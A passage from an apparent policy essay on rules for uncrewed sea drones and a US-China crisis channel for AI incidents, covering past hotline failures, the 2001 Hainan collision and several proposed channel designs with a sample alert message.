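| 0 minutes | 2 miles away. The operator's screen freezes, and the cutter's crew notices nothing. | 2 miles away. The screen freezes. The gun locks, and the boat waits 20 seconds for the link to return. |
| 1 minute | 1.75 miles. The cutter radios the boat. Nobody answers, because the operator's radio works through the same link. | 1.9 miles. The boat has turned away and is showing the loss-of-control signal. A recorded message names its owner. |
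| 3 minutes | 1.25 miles. The cutter's crew can see the gun and sounds the siren. The operator suspects an attack and asks for a helicopter. | 2.1 miles. The owner's nearest ship radios the cutter to confirm that the link has failed. |
| 6 minutes | 0.5 miles. The captain must move the cutter quickly or open fire. | 2.4 miles. The boat is withdrawing at 6 knots. The cutter's crew films it and leaves it alone. |

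Most of the benefit comes from the boat turning away, because the captain can see that without trusting the recorded message or knowing what the lights mean. That benefit remains even if only the boat's owner follows the rules. An agreement adds a promise that the cutter will not seize the boat. It also gives the owner a quick way to learn that nobody has attacked the boat, since a frozen screen could be caused by a fault, jamming or a missile.

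The rules work less well if the rival caused the failure. If a cutter's crew can drive a patrol boat away by jamming it, they will probably do so again. The owner might then program its boats to carry on when jammed, which leads back to the middle column. It would be better for the boat to withdraw a few miles, hold there and record the direction of the jamming signal, so that its owner has evidence for a protest.

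A fault might also lock the rudder, leaving the boat unable to turn. The cutter's captain would then have only the signal and the radio message to rely on. Even so, moving the cutter would be safer than shooting, if there is room.

### Rules that nobody can inspect

The first objection to these rules is that outsiders cannot verify autonomy. CNAS agrees that they can't readily tell whether a person or software is steering a craft, or what would make it fire. But they can check its position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons, from a distance and without anyone's permission. Shugart therefore favours rules about those things. Such rules also suit China better than inspections would, because Beijing tends to think trust must come before verification and suspects that verification favours the stronger side.

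Good behaviour in past encounters is only moderate evidence about the next one. If a rival's drones failed to keep their distance in 3% of encounters, they would still have about a 5% chance of keeping it 100 times in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A software update could also change their behaviour overnight.

Governments will face the same difficulty in wider talks. In early 2024, Breaking Defense wrote that a UN expert group in Geneva, which was supposed to work out binding law on military automation, had long been stalled. Rules on autonomous weapons from such talks could make human approval before firing a shared standard, including for navies, which the IMO code does not cover. But many of the drones at disputed reefs are unarmed, and weapons rules would not address a lost link or an unanswered radio call. Navies that want rules for those problems do not need to wait for the Geneva talks.

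Signals can also be false, so a captain should give more weight to what a craft does than to what it broadcasts. A single false claim of lost control is hard to disprove, but a navy that made such claims repeatedly would find it awkward to explain them at a yearly review like INCSEA's.

The hardest objection is that grey-zone operations depend on ambiguity. A government that wants to be able to deny owning a drone will not give it a signal that identifies the owner. CNAS says outsiders cannot readily verify who owns a craft or whether a commercial operator is working for a state. The rules could discourage anonymity by protecting only craft that identify themselves and answer the radio. A government that refused to claim its drone would have no right to complain if it lost the drone. Washington would have to accept the same rule, including for privately owned sea drones like the Lightfish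 that filmed a Chinese destroyer in June 2026.

Rules can also limit a confrontation that they fail to prevent. Agreements between India and China to restrict weapons along their disputed border did not stop deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but the soldiers mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down. Some Indians now consider them nearly meaningless because both sides regularly break them. CNAS also warns that a government may use a broken rule to justify retaliation, so an agreement that neither side means to keep could be worse than none.

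## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Signals and lost-link rules help the crews at the scene, but after a clash the two governments also need a way to talk. Each may have a damaged ship, an incomplete report and suspicions about the other's motives. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents. They already had two crisis lines, which China has often left unanswered.

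### The collision near Hainan, 2001

The leaders of the United States and China have had a hotline since 1998. Washington had good reason to use it on 1 April 2001, when two Chinese fighters intercepted an American EP-3 about 70 miles south-east of the Chinese island of Hainan. The EP-3, a four-engined propeller aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, had 24 people aboard. One of the fighter pilots, Wang Wei, had already flown very close to the EP-3 when he approached again and hit its outer left propeller. His fighter broke up and he died. The EP-3 lost its nose cone and fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. He landed without permission at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan, while his crew destroyed as much of the secret equipment as they could.

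China said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, said the EP-3 had been flying straight and level on autopilot. He also said Washington had complained about dangerous intercepts the previous December, so the two governments had already discussed the problem without solving it.

Calls on the leaders' line went unanswered, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh. Even the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, struggled to reach anyone and did not meet a senior Chinese diplomat until that evening. American officials first saw the crew late on 3 April. By then President George W. Bush had publicly demanded their return, and Beijing was demanding an apology.

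On 11 April Prueher delivered a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without clearance, but did not accept blame for the collision. China let the crew go the next day and returned the aircraft in pieces in July.

An answered call on the first morning might have given China's leaders a second account before they committed themselves in public, though it would not have settled who hit whom. That could have mattered because analysts have long suspected that the Chinese military's first reports to those leaders blamed the American pilot. The silence probably made the crisis longer and angrier, but neither side fired and both governments ended the dispute without force.

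### Who picks up

The 2001 case had a precedent in May 1999, when President Bill Clinton waited about a week to speak to Jiang Zemin after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The United States and China added a defence telephone link in 2008. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, write that a call requires 48 hours' notice. China left the link dormant during the crisis over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. It never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several related military talks, which made the link unusable in practice.

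Soon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Here too, China refused. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

The defence link has had at least one apparent success. In late 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the link to tell his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes this call but warns that most crisis calls are classified. The public record may therefore understate how well such calls work, because governments complain about refused calls but usually don't disclose successful ones.

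China's neighbours have also had trouble reaching it on crisis lines. In January 2023 the Chinese and Philippine foreign ministries agreed on a direct line for maritime incidents. That August, Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine boats on their way to Second Thomas Shoal, and Philippine officials said they tried the line for hours without reaching anyone. In July 2024, two weeks after the clash in which a sailor lost his thumb, the two governments signed a new arrangement with several channels, including one between representatives chosen by their leaders. It also allowed for a line between the coast guards once they agreed on terms.

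Vietnam has party, foreign ministry and defence ministry hotlines to Beijing. During the oil rig confrontation of 2014, Vietnam's party leader reportedly asked to talk to Xi Jinping and was turned down. In 2024, the Vietnamese navy and the Chinese command responsible for the South China Sea agreed on their own hotline. It could be more useful in a clash at sea because it connects people who command ships.

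### Why Beijing lets it ring

American officials say that their Chinese counterparts compare crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver, who feels safer and drives faster. In Beijing's view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and they should leave. On that view, a reliable crisis line would make those patrols less risky and so easier to continue.

Silence is a coherent policy for a government that uses risk as pressure. But if Beijing meant its silence to restrain the United States, it does not seem to have worked. American surveillance flights continued through 2022 and 2023, when Beijing was answering very little.

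Beijing also has practical reasons not to answer calls during an incident. The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, and an officer can't safely give a foreign government an account of an incident before the party's leaders have settled on one. In the first hours, those leaders may know no more than the officer does, and answering could commit them to an account that turns out to be wrong. Refusing a call does them little immediate harm and is an easy way to show displeasure.

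American officials think crisis lines matter most when relations are bad, so punishing the other side by refusing to use them defeats their purpose. Kurt Campbell, then President Joe Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. But the United States has also let politics interfere with military contacts. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise. In 2023 it kept sanctions on Li Shangfu after he became defence minister, and Beijing gave the sanctions as a reason for refusing a meeting.

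If Beijing is staying silent to apply pressure, a better phone line will change little. If it is silent because officers lack permission to speak, the two governments could agree in advance on a short written message that commits neither side to anything and that a duty officer could send or acknowledge without asking the leadership. Both explanations are probably partly true.

### The cargo ship

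A case from spring 2026 shows why the two governments might want a channel specifically for AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays CNN's 18 September report of it. During the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship, but the military called off the operation after a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up.

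CNN based its account on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. If the account is right, this is the closest an AI error is known to have come to causing a clash between American and Chinese crews. The software only gave advice, but people believed it, an example of the automation bias that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns in 2003. Nothing had to happen at machine speed, and a second person with time to read caught the error.

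An incident line could hardly have prevented the boarding, because Washington would not call Beijing to ask about a ship it was preparing to seize. The line would have been valuable an hour later, if armed Americans had been standing on a Chinese ship that turned out to carry ordinary cargo.

Two days after CNN's report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York that included AI. Huxiu uses the timing to suggest that the near miss led to the channel, but acknowledges that neither government has connected the two. Others had been proposing such a channel for years, and officials had discussed AI at the Beijing summit in May.

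### What the governments agreed

The talks in New York included the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was part of their trade consultations, which helps explain why the US Treasury secretary has been the main American official speaking about it. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

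| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident line | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence," President Donald Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese text did not use the term. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could become awkward if one government ever has to decide whether a patrol boat's autopilot counts as "super intelligence."

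A separate agreement covers the armed forces. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) says the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel in a clash at a reef, since the ships and most of the drones belong to armed forces and coast guards.

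Progress over the next two months was slow. On 8 October China's foreign ministry would not say when the AI dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to "the competent department", Wallstreetcn reported. On 2 and 3 November officials from the two militaries met in Washington for the annual meeting of their crisis communications working group. Cynthia Carras led the American side and Senior Colonel Wang Wei the Chinese. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said the talks covered how to avoid miscalculation, Global Times (2026) reported. Neither side announced that the memorandum was ready.

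In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile relayed a South China Morning Post report that the memorandum was moving slowly because of disagreements within the American administration. Unlike the unanswered calls, this delay may have come mainly from Washington.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

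Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

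Those formulations differ a good deal. An uncrewed patrol boat could not fire by itself if a human must take part in any military decision, but it could if the rule covers only major actions. A burst from one machine gun beside a reef is not a major action by any ordinary standard, even if it leads to one. The meaning of involvement is also unclear, since under American policy the choice of where to deploy a weapon can already count as human judgement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

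On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still said the next AI dialogue was scheduled for that month. There are no known reports that the dialogue has taken place since, or that the militaries have signed their memorandum. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, giving officials another deadline.

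### Staffing, threshold and scope

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents call for an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. Bessent's Treasury has led for the United States. According to Huxiu, China had not named an office to run its end by late September. Its commerce ministry announced the first dialogue but is an unlikely choice to handle an overnight call about a drone.

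The threshold is contentious because it determines what each side has to admit. Huxiu reports that the two sides differ over who judges whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. China wants equal obligations and does not want Washington to define the terms alone. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, suggests that Beijing might want detailed written rules. According to the version in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the dialogue should first define a major risk, then settle which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one fails to report. That would be much stricter than the voluntary channel that most American proposals describe.

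Nobody has said publicly whether the channel covers military drones. Bessent has spoken of incidents involving "SI models", and in September he gave runaway AI agents as a main concern, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Both remarks suggest that he means the advanced models that companies sell, and what they might do on computer networks. A drone that loses its link and keeps going on fixed rules may contain no such model, though the two sides could still stretch "AI incidents" to cover it if both wanted to.

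That ambiguity would risk delaying the message during an incident. Suppose a drone loses contact with its operator and rams a Chinese cutter. The American officer on duty at the AI channel might leave it to the defence link, while the military office waited for the AI specialists to find out whether software was to blame. It would be safer to tell both offices to send the message first and do the paperwork later.

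### Five designs

Ruhl's proposal comes closest to the cases at sea. In his example, one of thousands of American autonomous systems malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system does next is unintended. He proposes that the two governments either create an AI hotline or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines.

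Ruhl's model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages home by commercial telegram, and its ambassador later said he could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to use it for notice of nuclear accidents and some missile launches. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI, which could include notice of large training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. Notice of new weapons seems the least likely part to survive negotiation, because much of their value comes from surprise.

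*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren for IAPS, starts from regular meetings modelled on the MMCA, the maritime talks that began in 1998. The two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue would have military and non-military subgroups, but military AI in the physical world, including drones, would go through the existing defence channels. The MMCA shows that such talks can last for decades, but also that China will suspend them when it is angry.

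Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS are more worried about advice from AI. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the May summit, they propose a standing channel through which leaders could find out whether an apparent signal was official policy, machine error or someone's manipulation. They also want both governments to test decision-support models for escalation bias before using them. Their evidence comes from models that are now old, such as Qwen2, which chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. The cargo ship case supports their proposal better than those scores do.

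Elmgren and Koh want a narrow, voluntary channel run by civilians, because governments often cut off military contacts first in a dispute. On the American side they suggest the State Department, with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On the Chinese side they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The channel would carry facts about malfunctions, theft, misuse and loss of control, but would leave out blame, intelligence and clearly hostile acts by a state.

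CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, deals more with communications equipment than with incidents. It would give leaders of nuclear-armed states a simple, secure device for exchanging messages over a network that could keep working when ordinary communications failed. The designs would be open, so each government could check them for hidden access. The system is meant for a crisis that might end in nuclear war, and several governments could use it at once.

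| Proposal | Who would run it | Would it handle a stray drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | A new line, or the existing ones | Yes, this is one of his examples |
| Godek and Elmgren | Standing dialogue with military and civilian subgroups | Yes, through existing defence channels |
| CSIS | Not specified | Yes, if its behaviour looked like a signal |
| Elmgren and Koh | Foreign ministries and AI agencies | Only if it caused, or threatened, very large harm |
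| CATALINK | Leaders' offices | Only once the clash had become a serious crisis |

The fourth row follows from their definition of an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". One boat drifting towards a cutter does not require such a response. The definition is sensible for stolen models or attacks on power grids, where the first people to call are technical experts. In a drone incident, someone has to reach the captain of a particular ship, and every civilian office the message passes through adds minutes.

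The military memorandum is probably the best channel for messages about a stray drone, with the AI channel as a backup. But China tends to cut military contacts first, as Elmgren and Koh point out. Sending the same message through both channels would take almost no extra effort. The post-incident review that Godek and Elmgren propose could then check whether anyone had read it.

None of these proposals does much for third countries. The Philippine navy is getting sea drones made in the United States, and China might ask Washington about one that only Manila can track. Taiwan has no part in the new channel. Washington could relay messages for Manila, but the two governments should first agree on which of them will answer questions about which drones, because a quick wrong answer would be worse than no answer.

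### A message about a stray drone

Elmgren and Koh want a standard template and suggest borrowing from existing ways of recording AI incidents, such as the OECD's reporting framework. Those records are mainly for people who study harm afterwards, but a captain with a drone approaching needs different facts. The table shows a draft first message for an invented case in which an American sea drone loses its link 15 nautical miles east of Scarborough Shoal.

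| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender and message number | US Pacific Fleet duty officer, message 1, with an authentication code |
| Times | Link lost 06:10 UTC; message sent 06:25 |
| Craft | Grey boat, 7 metres long, number 14 on the hull, nobody aboard |
| Last known position and movement | 15 nautical miles east of the shoal, heading west at 8 knots |
| Weapons | No gun or explosives |
| What has failed | Control link. The boat should have stopped by itself and has not |
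| What it may do next | Continue west for up to 30 hours. It cannot answer the radio |
| What the sender is doing | One unarmed tug is on its way to collect it |
| Request | Keep clear, hold fire and acknowledge receipt |
| Contact at the scene | The tug's name and radio channel |
| Next message | 06:45, or sooner if anything changes |

At 8 knots the boat would cover 15 miles in about an hour and 53 minutes. It has already gone 2 miles by the time the Americans send the message, so the time of the last position matters as much as the position. A message that arrives within 20 minutes is useful, but the boat would cover the 15 miles long before a conversation that needs 48 hours' notice could begin.

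The message leaves out the cause of the failure and any apology. Nobody knows the cause after 15 minutes, and a duty officer who had to explain it would need clearance from a lawyer and probably a minister. The message asks only for a receipt, which an office can send automatically. Beijing could read it and warn its ships without saying anything, which suits a government that dislikes talking under pressure. The 1963 link between Washington and Moscow also carried text rather than voice, partly because text is harder to mistranslate and leaves time to think.

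China could check the boat's position, course, shape and silence within minutes, but it could not check the claim that the boat carries no explosives. A navy could send such a message to cover a deliberate probe. The receiving captain should therefore keep his distance and prepare to stop the boat, much as he would with a craft showing a loss-of-control signal. The message makes an innocent explanation more likely but doesn't prove it, and it gives Beijing a written claim to produce later if the claim was false.

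The warning also has to reach Chinese ships, some of which belong to the coast guard or militia. If a defence ministry office receives it but does not pass it on, the captain of a coast guard cutter will not know about it. The two sides should test the relay to ships as well as the line between them.

### Seconds against minutes

A channel between officials is too slow to stop the first exchange of fire, because automated systems can act in seconds and officials need minutes at best to communicate. If two systems answered each other every 30 seconds, a message that took 20 minutes would arrive after 40 responses. In the earlier model, where each side uses 1.2 times the force it received, the 40th response would have about 1,500 times the force of the initial attack, assuming neither side ran out of ammunition. Only limits set in advance, such as locked guns or a cap on responses, can stop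 an exchange like that.

The channel is meant to keep an incident from leading to retaliation. Governments have usually taken hours to decide whether to retaliate. In 1964 American aircraft took off eleven hours after the last shot in the Tonkin Gulf. In 2019 Trump had most of a day between the loss of the RQ-4 drone and the planned strikes. In June 2026 the United States struck Iran the day after the Apache went down. In each case a text sent within half an hour would have arrived in time, but a call that needed 48 hours' notice, as calls on the US-China defence link do, would have come after the decision.

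A warning that arrives in time can still fail. Iran called the Apache collision an accident, and the United States struck anyway. Johnson's government is unlikely to have believed a message from Hanoi denying the second attack, since it discounted its own captain's doubts. A warning helps most when the government receiving it would rather not fight and is looking for a reason to wait. Washington was in that position in 2016, when it took back the underwater glider even though it did not accept China's account.

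The United States and China have more to lose from a war than the United States did in those cases, so each would probably be more eager to believe an innocent explanation. But if the first message about a "stray" drone arrives 20 minutes after the drone has killed two sailors, it will look like an excuse. An operator should therefore send the message when the drone's link fails, even though most such failures will end harmlessly.

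A government can also use the pause to stop its own machines from starting a second round of fighting on their own. It could order nearby uncrewed craft to turn away and lock their weapons for an hour, then report the order in its next message. The rival could see the craft turn away, though it couldn't confirm that their weapons were locked. If it gave the same order, neither government would spend that hour waiting to see whether the other's software would attack. Locking weapons is risky if the first attack was deliberate, so a commander would probably keep crewed ships ready to defend themselves.

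Frequent use would make the line more reliable. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies, and Washington and Moscow sent regular test messages over their link throughout the Cold War. A daily test would not make Beijing answer, but it would show within 24 hours if Beijing had stopped answering. American commanders would then know before the next incident not to count on the line, and could keep their drones further away.
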